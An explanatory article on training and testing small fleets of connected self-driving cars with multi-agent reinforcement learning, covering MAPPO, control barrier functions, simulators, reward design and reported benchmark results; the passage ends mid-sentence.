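# Training and testing small fleets of self-driving cars to drive together safely

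## Why cars that drive well alone can drive badly together

A connected car, which researchers call a connected and automated vehicle (CAV), is a self-driving car that exchanges messages with other cars or with roadside equipment. When a small fleet of roughly two to twenty connected cars shares a stretch of road, each car's software must choose a speed and a steering angle several times a second while the software in the others does the same. One way to prepare the cars is to train their software jointly, by trial and error in a simulator, and then add a separate program that stops unsafe commands before they reach the motor and the steering.

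Training each car on its own would be simpler, but a choice that is sensible for one car can still be bad for the group. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopDistill* that a decision made from a single car's perspective may resolve that car's immediate encounter without helping the cars around it make progress.

### Three cars at a roundabout

Suppose cars A and B are circulating in a single-lane roundabout, with B a short way behind A. Car C is approaching on an entry road and will reach the roundabout at about the same moment that A passes the entry. B can't overtake A, so the cars can pass the merging point in three orders: C-A-B, A-C-B or A-B-C. A must slow down to make room if C goes first, and C must brake and wait for both if it goes last. Chen and Cassandras (2025) analyze the same layout in *Optimal Safe Sequencing and Motion Control for Mixed Traffic Roundabouts*,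 except that a human drives one of their circulating cars.

Look at just A and C for a moment, and give each of them two options.

| | C keeps going | C gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps going | Collision | A loses nothing, C waits |
| A gives way | C loses nothing, A slows briefly | Both slow down and the gap goes to waste |

C should wait if A keeps going and drive if A gives way, so C has no right move until A's move is settled, and the same is true for A. A best response is the best option given what the others choose, and a Nash equilibrium is a situation in which everyone is playing a best response. The table has two Nash equilibria, at the top right and the bottom left. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the general point that no single optimal policy exists when there are several actors, because each actor's best response depends on the policies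 of the rest. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes that Nash equilibria can be arbitrarily bad, so it matters which one the cars reach.

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) replaced the human-driven cars in drone recordings of a roundabout in Aachen, Germany, with simulated connected ones. In one recording, an entering driver waited 5.4 seconds while three circulating cars went by. In the simulated rerun, the entering car went straight in, and the nearest circulating car braked briefly from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. That small delay saved the entering car a much longer wait. Over all the recordings, human drivers had a 50% chance of entering first when the circulating car was 3.89 seconds from the merging point, compared with 1.39 seconds for the simulated cars.

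Xu and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the messages, since each connected car receives the others' routes, while a human at the entry has to guess who is about to turn off. But the difference is also partly due to their cars ignoring right of way, which the human drivers had to respect.

The same kind of trade works when a car needs to change lanes. Robohub's *A fleet of miniature cars for experiments in cooperative driving* (2018) describes an experiment with 16 model cars at the University of Cambridge. A blocked car announced its lane change, and the cars behind in the new lane slowed to make space. The blocked car did not have to queue, and traffic kept flowing.

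### Three ways to settle who goes first

The simplest option is a fixed traffic rule, such as "entering cars always yield", which needs no messages and hardly any computing. In the example, it always produces A-B-C, even when a small concession from A would let C in. If cars keep coming around the ring, C can wait at the line for a long time.

A central coordinator, usually a roadside computer that picks the order in which all the cars cross, can do better. *Combining Cooperative Re-Routing with Intersection Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the coordinator as a database of the junction's geometry and all the connected cars' trajectories, with a control zone where the cars communicate with it. In Chen and Cassandras's system, each connected car transmits its position, speed, current control input and intended exit. The coordinator lists the possible orders,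 discards those that fail a safety check, predicts the outcome of each remaining order over a short horizon, and picks the one with the best combination of speed, energy use and comfort.

Searching every order in which the cars could go is easy with three cars, but the number of orders grows quickly. Ten cars from ten separate lanes can go in 3.6 million orders, and twenty cars from twenty lanes in about 2.4 billion billion. Searching over every car's position as well takes even more computation. According to *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations* (Akbari and Thunberg, 2025), the time and memory for such a search grow as k^N, where N is the number of cars and k is the number of steps into which the planner divides each car's path. With k = 100, three cars give a million combinations and ten cars give 10^20.

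Central planning can still work for small fleets despite these numbers, because the planner doesn't have to search every possibility. For a junction with 20 cars, Akbari and Thunberg measured 1.93 seconds for a classic scheduler and 0.047 seconds for their own method, which solves a chain of two-dimensional problems instead of the full problem. *Distributed Optimization for Traffic Light Control and Connected Automated Vehicle Coordination* (2024) reports that a central solver's average time rose from 13 milliseconds with 10 agents to 167 with 30, while the time for a version that splits the work among the agents rose from 12 to 53. The safety program by Xu and colleagues has to issue a new command every 100 milliseconds. Its centralised version missed that deadline with 20 or more cars. The decentralised version, in which each car broadcasts its state and route once per step and then computes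 its own command, averaged 8 milliseconds even with 50 cars.

A central scheduler could probably handle the computing for a fleet of five. The requirements that are harder to meet are equipment at every junction, a dependable link to it, and a traffic model good enough to plan with. For example, Akbari and Thunberg's fast method assumes fixed paths, exact positions and no human drivers.

The third option is to let the cars learn a policy, a function that turns what a car observes into a driving command. Running a policy takes very little computing because all the searching happened during training. The policy in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a neural network with about 140,000 adjustable numbers, which take up less than half a megabyte. It takes as input the positions and movements of a few nearby cars, which the car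 gets from messages or its own sensors. Engineers don't have to write a rule for cases such as C arriving half a second before A with B close behind.

A learned policy comes with no safety guarantee. Training adjusts the policy to raise a score, and collisions lower that score, so training makes collisions rarer but does not rule them out. Driving also tends to get worse on roads that differ from the training roads.

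### How the cars learn together

Training proceeds in small time steps, often a tenth of a second each. At every step, car C receives an observation. In the system of Beerwerth and colleagues, this is a list of 32 numbers, measured from C's viewpoint, that includes the distances to the road edges and the lane centre and the positions of a fixed number of nearby cars. The policy turns the list into an action, here a target speed and a steering angle. The simulator moves all three cars according to their actions and then gives each car a reward, which is a single number. Beerwerth and colleagues add points for following the lane centre and for speed, and subtract points for collisions and for coming too close to a car or a road edge.

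An episode is one complete run of the scene, from the moment A, B and C appear until all of them are through, or something has gone wrong, or time is up. The training program adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting a little less:

total = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Fang and colleagues use γ = 0.99 with a decision every half second, so a reward ten seconds away still counts for 82% of its value. C's policy can therefore learn to brake now to get a clean entry a few seconds later.

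All of this would apply to a single car, but in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the policies of A, B and C change during the same training run. Suppose that early on A never brakes for anyone, so C's policy learns to wait. Later A's policy improves and starts to open gaps, so C's habit of waiting becomes a mistake. Once C starts to use the gaps, the best behaviour for A shifts again. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this problem non-stationarity. Each learner's environment includes the other learners, so it changes as they learn. Methods for a single learner assume a fixed environment, and when that assumption fails, training may never settle.

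A also has no reason to learn to brake for C if it is rewarded only for its own speed, since braking lowers that reward. Fang and colleagues give the whole group one shared reward, which rises with the average progress of all the cars and falls for every car that has not finished. A short delay for A then increases the reward if it saves C a much longer one.

Most current systems reduce the moving-target problem through centralised training with decentralised execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) distinguishes this approach from two alternatives: a central controller that also makes the decisions on the road, and cars that both learn and act entirely on their own. Training normally takes place in a simulator, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, and the training program uses the simulator's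 complete information about every car. A second neural network, the critic, takes in the whole scene and estimates how much reward is still to come. If car A brakes and the result is better than the critic estimated, the training program makes braking more likely in similar situations.

The critic is used only during training. On the road, each car acts on its own observation plus whatever communication the design allows, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). So the critic may have had B's exact speed during training even when A was blocking C's view of B, but on the road C's policy has only the data from C's sensors and the messages C receives. In the system of Beerwerth and colleagues, the cars run identical copies of one policy, so A and C behave differently only because their observations differ.

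### Measuring safety and movement

Engineers use a safety margin, h, to measure how close C has come to hitting another car or leaving the road. It is the clearance to the other car or the road edge, minus a required minimum. Xu and colleagues require 10 centimetres between cars in their simulations, so if C is 2.1 metres from A, h is 2.0 metres. A negative h means the car is closer than the required minimum.

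Checking that h is still positive is a poor safeguard, because by the time it reaches zero the cars are already too close. A barrier condition acts earlier by limiting how fast the margin may shrink:

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the margin that the cars may use up in one step. With λ = 0.2 and h = 2.0 metres, the next margin must be at least 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 metres, so C and A may close by at most 40 centimetres in that step, which is 4 m/s at ten steps per second. If the margin falls to 1.6 metres, the next limit is 1.28 metres, and the cars may close by only 32 centimetres. The margin can approach zero but can't go below it, provided that some command meets the condition at every step. Such a command may not always exist, because brakes have limits and the condition covers only one step ahead. The function h is called a control barrier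 function, or CBF.

A whole fleet has two main scores. The first is collisions per kilometre, which is the number of collisions divided by the total distance driven by all the cars. Sixteen cars at 5 m/s cover a total of 4.8 kilometres in a minute. Xu and colleagues count a crash between two cars twice, once for each car, so one such crash in that minute gives 2 / 4.8, or about 0.42 collisions per kilometre. Comparing these rates across experiments is risky. For example, Beerwerth and colleagues report collisions per 100 metres for model cars 22 centimetres long. Measured in car lengths, that distance is equivalent to about two kilometres for an ordinary car.

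The second score is throughput, the number of cars that complete their route per unit of time. If A, B and C all finish within six seconds, throughput is 0.5 cars per second.

It is easy to improve a fleet's score for either safety or traffic flow if the other doesn't matter. Cars never hit anything if they never leave the entry line, and they move a lot of traffic if they charge into every gap, until they crash. Training and testing a fleet aims to avoid both failures at once.

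Both appear in the simulations of Fang and colleagues, who sent groups of six to twelve vehicles through several road layouts. The share of connected cars ranged from a quarter to all of them. The table compares a simple booking system, in which cars reserve road space first come, first served, with two jointly trained methods, MAPPO and MADQN. "Success" means that every vehicle got through in time without a collision or an invalid movement. "Collision" is the share of runs in which a connected car hit something.

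| Method | Roundabout: success | Roundabout: collision | Intersection: success | Intersection: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 47.9% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO (learned) | 97.1% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 0.8% |
| MADQN (learned) | 98.1% | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.6% |

The booking system kept the connected cars from colliding, but it failed to clear the roundabout in more than half of the runs, and about one vehicle in five there never reached its exit. On a merging road, the same system got every vehicle through in every run, so its performance depends heavily on the road layout. The learned methods moved far more traffic through the roundabout, but at the intersection MAPPO had a collision in roughly one run out of 125, a rate far too high for a real junction.

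However, collisions can be reduced without reducing traffic flow. Xu and colleagues further trained policies whose cars collided often, using a safety program to correct their commands. After this training, with the safety program switched off, collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre and throughput had risen from 0.86 to 1.02 cars per second.

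## Setting up the training

Beerwerth and colleagues trained their policy with SigmaRL, an open-source framework that Xu, Hu and Alrifaee introduced in *SigmaRL* (2024). The original version trains four cars at one junction in under an hour on a single processor. Beerwerth and colleagues later ran it with a deeper network and four times as much simulated driving. Because its setup is public and small, SigmaRL is a good example of the choices engineers face before training starts.

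### Roads, cars and physics

SigmaRL's main map copies a laboratory track, with an eight-lane intersection in the middle, a highway loop around it and ramps between the two. The cars train only at the intersection. Most ordinary traffic is uneventful, so if they trained on the whole map, most of the simulated driving would teach them little. The opposite approach is to use as much road as possible. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 kilometres of lanes, using a random 200-by-200-metre square for each episode.

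Four cars share SigmaRL's junction during training. Each car observes only two others regardless of fleet size, so the same network works in larger fleets. The original tests used 6 to 15 cars. Every car starts in a random place with a random route. In the version by Beerwerth and colleagues, a car that collides or leaves the junction reappears somewhere new. Random restarts create difficult situations that a partly trained fleet would seldom get into on its own.

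The simulator needs a vehicle model, which is a set of equations for how a car moves in response to its commands. SigmaRL uses the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that the tyres never skid:

ẋ = v · cos(ψ + β)

ẏ = v · sin(ψ + β)

ψ̇ = (v / L) · cos β · tan δ

β = arctan((ℓ / L) · tan δ)

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The car's centre of mass is at (x, y), v is the car's speed, and ψ is its heading, the direction in which the body points. δ is the front wheel's steering angle, L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), and ℓ is the distance from the rear axle to the centre of mass. The slip angle β is the difference between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of mass is moving. In a bend, β is nonzero even without skidding, because the rear wheel follows a tighter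 curve than the front one.

Suppose car C has a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, with its centre of mass halfway between the axles, and enters the roundabout at 5 m/s with its front wheels turned by 10 degrees. Then β is about 5 degrees and the heading changes by 18 degrees per second. In one 0.1-second step, C moves half a metre along a circle of radius 16 metres and turns 1.8 degrees.

Under the equations, C could follow the same circle at 15 m/s, but that takes a sideways acceleration of about 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Cars in Sisask and colleagues' own simulator likewise took sharp bends at impossible speeds. They added a friction limit of between 0.7 and 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity, drawn at random for each vehicle, so a car that enters a bend too fast runs wide. They also multiplied each vehicle's steering and acceleration by hidden random factors between 0.9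 and 1.1. Without these factors, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed simulator in which commands act on the car less directly.

Engineers can also write the bicycle model relative to the road, as Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, do:

ṗ = v · cos ψ / (1 − d · κ)

ḋ = v · sin ψ

ψ̇ = (v / L) · tan δ − κ · ṗ

v̇ = a

Here p is the distance travelled along a reference path, d is the car's sideways distance from that path, κ is the path's curvature and a is the acceleration command. The heading ψ is now measured from the direction of the path, and the slip angle is left out. This form suits safety checks because staying on the road means keeping d within a limit.

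### What each car observes

The 32 numbers in a SigmaRL observation break down as follows.

| What car C receives | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Its own speed | 1 |
| Its distance from the lane centre | 1 |
| Its distances to the left and right lane edges | 2 |
| Three points on the lane centre ahead, two coordinates each | 6 |
| For each of two nearby cars: four corners (8), velocity (2) and distance (1) | 22 |

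Part of this list is redundant, since C could work out its distance to A from the positions of A's corners, and the corners from A's position, heading and size. Xu, Hu and Alrifaee found that the redundancy helps a lot. They trained variants that each lacked one feature of the design and tested them with eight cars at a roundabout that wasn't used in training. With the full design, cars hit each other in 0.26% of time steps. The figure rose to 2.10% when the policy received position, heading and size instead of corners, and to 4.78% when it did not receive the distances. A small network with only a million samples to learn from apparently does better if it doesn't also have to learn the geometry.

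Connected cars can supply most of this information themselves, since each car can compute its corners from its own position and dimensions and broadcast them. However, the 32 numbers don't include A's intended exit, so C's policy has only A's movement to indicate whether A is about to leave the roundabout or stay on it. Adding the intended exit to the observation would be an obvious use of the messages.

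### Speed and steering, or a list of manoeuvres

SigmaRL's policy controls speed and steering directly. The network's four outputs are a mean and a spread for each command. During training, the program draws each command's value at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread, which leads the cars to try new behaviour. It then squeezes the values into the range from −1 to 1 and scales them to the permitted commands, which in the original version were up to 0.8 m/s and 35 degrees in either direction.

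Some systems use a grid of fixed values instead. Sisask and colleagues use seven accelerations and thirteen steering angles. Their simulator's default grid contained only sharp steering angles, and the cars struggled to stay aligned with the road until the researchers replaced some of the sharpest with angles of a few degrees.

A third option is a short list of manoeuvres. Ahmad and colleagues use five: cruise, speed up, yield, change lane left and change lane right. A separate controller works out the steering and acceleration.

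Continuous commands allow small adjustments, such as slowing by half a metre per second to open a gap, and engineers don't have to decide in advance which manoeuvres a fleet will need. But they make the search during training much larger. A car that makes ten decisions per second makes 200 in a 20-second crossing, and training has to work out which ones mattered. If the car instead chooses from a list of two-second manoeuvres, it makes only ten decisions, and an engineer can read them in a log. A list also makes it easier to enforce safety in the lower-level controller, but it limits the cars to the manoeuvres on it.

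There is little clear evidence on whether continuous or discrete commands work better. In tests by Fang and colleagues, MAPPO with continuous commands did better on two of the three layouts, and MADQN with discrete commands did slightly better at the roundabout. The two methods also learn in different ways, so the type of command may not explain the difference in results.

The last choice is whether the cars share one network. In SigmaRL they do, so the experience of all four cars improves the same policy, and adding a car to the fleet requires no new training. Unless the observation includes the vehicle's type, sharing works less well when the vehicles differ, since a truck needs more room to turn than a small car. With a shared network, two cars in exactly mirrored positions may also both stop or both go, because they get equivalent observations.

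### One iteration of MAPPO

SigmaRL trains its policy with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO). "Proximal" means that each update should keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data.

In each training iteration, the program first freezes the policy and lets the cars drive until it has collected 4,096 samples. Each sample contains an observation, the command the policy drew, the probability of drawing that command, and the reward that followed.

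Next, the program uses the critic to work out which commands turned out better than expected. In the intersection system of Fang and colleagues, a policy gets 44 numbers about its own car and its surroundings, while the critic gets the 44 numbers of all eight vehicles, or 352 in total. For each step, the program computes

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(next scene) − V(current scene)

where V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. (This δₜ has nothing to do with the steering angle.) Suppose the critic's estimate is 5.0 when A brakes to let C in. Braking costs A some speed, so the reward for that step is −0.2, but C now has a clear gap and the critic's estimate rises to 5.8. With γ = 0.99, δₜ = −0.2 + 0.99 × 5.8 − 5.0 = 0.54, so braking did better than expected.

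The critic can be wrong, especially early in training, so the program also counts the differences at later steps:

advantage = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Fang and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which gives a weight of 54% to the difference ten decisions later. A larger λ relies less on the critic and more on what happened in that particular run, including luck.

Then comes the update. For each sample, the program compares how likely the command is under the new policy and under the old one:

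ρ = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

It adjusts the network to increase the average of

min(ρ · advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage)

where "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Fang and colleagues use ε = 0.2. If A's braking had a positive advantage, the update makes braking more likely, but only until ρ reaches 1.2. Beyond that point, the sample no longer pushes the policy in either direction. A command with a negative advantage stops having an effect once ρ falls below 0.8.

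The limit matters more in a fleet than for a single car. The samples come from traffic in which all four cars used the old policy. If the cars drive very differently under the new policy, the traffic changes too, and training on advantages computed from the old samples can reinforce the wrong actions.

In the training run of Beerwerth and colleagues, the program goes through the 4,096 samples 30 times in batches of 512, making 240 small adjustments to the policy. It also adjusts the critic to bring its estimates closer to the rewards that followed. Then the cars drive again with the new policy. After 1,000 iterations, the program has used about four million samples, and it keeps the best policy from the whole run.

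The discount factor γ applies per decision, so comparing it between systems can mislead if they make decisions at different rates. The original SigmaRL has the same γ as the system by Fang and colleagues, but it makes a decision every 0.05 seconds instead of every 0.5 seconds. A reward ten seconds away therefore keeps 13% of its value in SigmaRL, compared with 82% in their system, so SigmaRL's training puts most of its weight on the next few seconds.

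The original SigmaRL policy learned from one million samples, or about 14 hours of simulated driving. In one-minute tests on four maps, its cars averaged more than 80% of their top speed and collided in fewer than 1% of time steps. The policy had learned something general about driving, but it was far from safe. At a new intersection with six cars, collisions occurred in 0.96% of time steps, which is about eleven or twelve of the 1,200 steps in a minute, and most of them were with a lane edge.

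### Picking manoeuvres above a safe controller

Ahmad and colleagues build safety into the training from the start, with a two-level system. In the upper level, a policy picks one of the five manoeuvres based on the car's own observation. The lower level solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the command that comes closest to the manoeuvre's target speed and heading, among those that satisfy the barrier condition for every nearby car and for the road edges. A second learned network tunes this problem, for instance by setting how quickly a safety margin may shrink. When a car completes its manoeuvre or runs out of time, it picks the next one without waiting for the other cars.

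The tests ran 15 to 40 cars at once in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The table shows the share of cars that reached their destination. "Best earlier method" is the highest score among four learned methods without the safe controller, and "random manoeuvres" keeps the safe controller but picks from the list at random.

| Road | Best earlier method | Random manoeuvres | HMARL-CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
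| Merging | 48% | 94% | 99% |
| Intersection | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| Roundabout | 85% | 68% | 99% |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 65% | 99% |
| Tollgate | 11% | 91% | 99% |

The random column shows that the safe controller gets more than 90% of the cars through the merging road and the tollgate even when manoeuvres are chosen at random. Learning which manoeuvre to pick adds more than 30 percentage points at the roundabout and the bottleneck, where some cars have to give way at the right moment.

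Ahmad and colleagues also trained an ordinary one-level MAPPO policy, and no car reached its destination on any of the five roads. This probably has more to do with the training set-up than with a limit of one-level policies, because SigmaRL's policy also has one level and drives reasonably well in its own simulator.

The paper includes a theorem that cars stay safe as long as their commands satisfy the barrier condition, yet between 1% and 7% of cars failed, depending on the road and the version of the method. The theorem may still be correct, because the controller predicts motion with the bicycle equations, while MetaDrive moves the cars with a more detailed physics engine. The theorem also assumes that a suitable command exists at every step. In addition, the success rate counts cars that run out of time as failures, not only cars that crash. When Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes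 from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%, partly because cars got stuck while changing lanes and ran out of time.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* that solving an optimisation problem for every car at every step also slows down training. In their method, the upper level picks a target position instead of a manoeuvre, and the lower level removes the unsafe part of the command with a calculation that takes less computation. They trained with three agents and report nearly perfect safety with up to 21. However, these agents were simple simulated robots among obstacles, not cars on roads.

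### Correcting an equilibrium plan

CoopDistill, the system by Fang and colleagues, begins with a planner that needs no training. The planner keeps every car on a fixed path and chooses only the accelerations, looking four seconds ahead. It treats the choice as a potential game, in which one common score rises whenever a car improves its own payoff by changing only its own move. The plan with the highest common score is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

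A car on a fixed path can arrive earlier or later but can't move sideways, so cars can get stuck waiting for each other in the middle of a junction, and no change in timing will free them. The learned policy deals with this by correcting the plan. It can change a car's acceleration by up to 1.5 m/s², shift its arrival at a conflict point by up to a second, and move its path sideways by up to three metres.

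Training has two stages. First, the program takes situations from the planner's own driving, tries eight random sets of corrections in each, and simulates what follows. If the best set beats the plan, the network learns to imitate it. The "distillation" in the name refers to this copying of good examples into a network. The second stage trains the network with MAPPO. The share of episodes that come from the 32 scenes the planner handled worst grows from a quarter at the start to half at the end.

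On the road, the system simulates the next three seconds with and without the corrections. It uses the uncorrected plan if the corrections lead to a predicted collision involving a connected car or to less progress. The corrections passed this check in 69% of decisions. The check covers the commands of all the connected cars together, so it needs a coordinator or a lot of shared data, whereas a SigmaRL car can decide alone.

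The table shows the share of runs in which every vehicle got through safely and the average delay per vehicle. The bargaining planner is another method that doesn't use learning.

| Method | Merging | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium plan alone | 86.9%, 13.7 s | 71.7%, 30.0 s | 86.9%, 11.5 s |
| Bargaining planner | 90.2%, 16.8 s | 98.3%, 22.0 s | 77.1%, 13.0 s |
| MAPPO alone | 100%, 12.9 s | 97.1%, 23.5 s | 78.5%, 11.8 s |
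| CoopDistill | 100%, 10.3 s | 98.8%, 21.8 s | 89.0%, 10.6 s |

CoopDistill's connected cars had no collisions in 1,440 runs, including at the intersection, where MAPPO alone had a few. At the roundabout, the bargaining planner did almost as well as CoopDistill without any training, so the evidence for learning comes mainly from the other two layouts. The intersection comparison with the equilibrium planner also calls for caution, because Fang and colleagues chose most of those test scenes by looking for ones in which that planner failed or was slow.

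The practice on hard scenes seems to help, but the evidence is limited. In the most crowded intersection scenes, it raised success from 62.5% to 93.8%, but that is a change from 10 to 15 out of only 16 scenes, and each version was trained only once.

### A billion kilometres of self-play

In self-play, every road user in the simulator runs the policy that is being trained. SigmaRL already works this way with four cars. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used self-play with up to 150 road users in each of 38,400 simulated worlds. Their simulator, Gigaflow, simulated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At their estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000.

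All the road users share one network with six million adjustable numbers, about 40 times as many as in SigmaRL's policy. Extra inputs specify whether the network is driving a car, a truck or a bicycle, and how much weight its reward puts on things like comfort and red lights. The simulator draws these weights at random, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. No driver receives another driver's weights or destination. The training method is ordinary PPO, the single-agent version of MAPPO, except that the program discards samples with an advantage close to zero. Because most driving is uneventful, this removes up to 80% of the samples.

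The drivers learned to take turns merging, get through crowded roundabouts and clear occasional gridlocks, although nobody programmed them to cooperate and each one is rewarded only for its own trip. The policy then beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks without any training on them. On one, which replays scenes from real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, of which the researchers counted five as avoidable by the policy.

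In Gigaflow's best-known result, the policy averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents. But the other road users in that test ran the same policy, so the figure is weak evidence of how safely it would drive among road users that behave differently. The policy also receives nearly exact positions and speeds, which *Pictura* (2026) points out hardly any on-board sensors can supply. In a connected fleet, messages between cars could supply some of this data, but only about the cars that send them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains policies in self-play directly from images.

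Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for Tartu, using a network a tenth of the size and far less driving. On one set of CARLA routes, the policy that got furthest completed 84% of the distance, compared with 97% for Gigaflow, but its driving score was 29 out of 100, compared with 93. Much of the gap comes from traffic lights and stop signs, which their training treated differently from the benchmark. Their collision rates with other vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Because the map, network, reward and amount of driving all differed, the comparison can't show how much of Gigaflow's success is due to scale.

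Training a small fleet probably doesn't require all of this. The random mix of driving styles is the easiest idea to borrow, and it addresses one of the most common ways joint training fails.

### How training goes wrong

The moving-target problem shows up first in the reward curve. The average reward climbs, drops without any change in settings, and climbs again as the cars adapt to each other's new behavior. Even if the curve is smooth, the cars may have adapted only to their current partners. A simple test is to save copies of the policy during training and let the newest version drive among the older ones. If it collides with a version from a few hundred iterations earlier, its skill depends on how its current partners drive. Including the older copies in the training traffic is a common remedy, and *TerraZero* (2026) describes it as part of standard self-play.

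A fleet can also settle on a convention that works only among cars trained together. In the roundabout example, "A gives way" and "C gives way" are both equilibria. One training run may end with the first and another with the second, and each fleet will do well in its own tests. But if car A from the second run meets car C from the first, neither will give way. In the opposite mix, both will brake. Engineers can look for this problem by training several fleets from different random starts and testing mixtures of their cars.

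Sisask and colleagues saw something similar in CARLA. Their car would pull out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Their car and the oncoming one braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road. Blockages of various kinds ended 17% of the scenarios. The other vehicles followed CARLA's fixed rules, so they did not respond as another copy of the policy might have.

Coordinating with people matters most, but *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unable to do it safely. Its method rewards driving that is likely under a model of human drivers. *Self-play reinforcement learning with minimal human data produces human-compatible autonomous driving policies* (2026) reports that half an hour of recorded human driving is enough for self-play policies to coordinate well with people.

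Overfitting to one junction is harder to notice because the reward stays high until the road changes. In CARLA, the policies of Sisask and colleagues sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns even though there was room to continue, probably because their training map had few such turns. The system by Ahmad and colleagues performed only slightly worse on a new road layout. With a lower level trained at the intersection and a newly trained upper level, 96% of cars got through the roundabout, compared with 99% when both levels trained there.

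The choice of observation can make the problem much worse. One of the SigmaRL variants received its surroundings in fixed map coordinates instead of from the car's own viewpoint. On the map that contained the training junction, its cars moved at about half their top speed and collided in 26% of time steps. On three new maps, they almost stopped, averaging 0.07 m/s or less. Part of this is poor learning, since the variant also had the lowest reward during training. But it had the lowest collision rate of all six versions at the new intersection and the on-ramp, so it would have looked like the best version there if judged only by collisions.

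## Writing a reward for both safety and traffic flow

If a reward only penalized collisions, the fleet would learn to stand still, so most driving rewards add up several terms. Cars gain points for progress towards their destination and for speed. They lose many points for a collision, a few for coming too close to something, and often a few more for harsh braking, which is uncomfortable for passengers.

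*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no standard definition of progress. Many systems reward speed or the distance covered in each step, so a car can collect reward while driving away from its goal. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, avoid this by counting only the part of each movement that points along the car's route. Some of the reward functions in the review also encourage overtaking, although it adds a little risk. The review concludes that progress and safety are hard to separate, because rewarding cars for moving can cause accidents, but without that reward they have no incentive to set off.

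### The price of a collision

Suppose car C is waiting at the roundabout and sees a gap. Entering now saves 3 seconds, worth 1 point each, but it causes a collision with probability p, and a collision costs P points. On average, entering is better than waiting if

3 − p · P > 0, which means p < 3 / P

With a penalty of 100, C should enter whenever the risk is below 3%. A car that took a 3% risk at every roundabout would crash about once in 33 entries. With a penalty of 100,000, the limit falls to 0.003%, or one crash in about 33,000 entries. A half-trained policy crashes far more often than that when it enters, so it scores best by almost always waiting.

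The same calculation applies to a whole drive. If C earns 1 point per second while moving at 10 m/s, a collision penalty of 100 points cancels out 100 seconds of driving, or one kilometre. Any policy that averages more than a kilometre between collisions then scores better than a parked car. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls this break-even distance an indifference point and estimates it for nine published reward functions. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States would score better than a parked car.

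For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human drivers' rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, where driving is harder. At 1 point per second and 10 m/s, C's penalty would have to be 80 million points to match the US rate and about 2.5 million to match the San Francisco rate.

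One objection to such penalties is that they would stall training. Early policies crash all the time, so staying still would earn more reward than driving, and the cars would never get the practice they need. *Reward (Mis)design* replies that the reward is part of the definition of the task and shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. That seems right in principle, but it doesn't stop the cars from learning to stay still. Engineers can at least train with a mild penalty and use a strict one to decide whether the finished policy is good enough.

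### Whose seconds count

So far, only C's time has counted. Suppose that A has to brake when C enters and loses 1 second, and that a collision costs both cars 100 points. If the team's reward is the sum of the cars' rewards, entering is better when

3 − 1 − p · 200 > 0, which means p < 1%

Under its own reward alone, C would accept a risk of up to 3% for the same gap. If C's entry instead delays A and B by 2 seconds each, the team loses a point overall, and C should wait even if entering is perfectly safe. Averaging the rewards instead of summing them doesn't change these limits, because it divides the gains and losses by the same number.

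A drawback of a team reward is that it doesn't show how much each car contributed. In a fleet of twenty, C's well-judged entry raises the average by only 0.1 points, while the other cars' good and bad moves may shift it much more, so the training program can't easily determine whether C's decision helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2021) address it with a method called CoPPO, which coordinates how much each agent's policy changes in an update.

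Coordinated Policy Optimization, or CoPO, has a similar name but changes the reward itself. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, give each car a blend of its own reward and the average reward of the cars within 10 metres:

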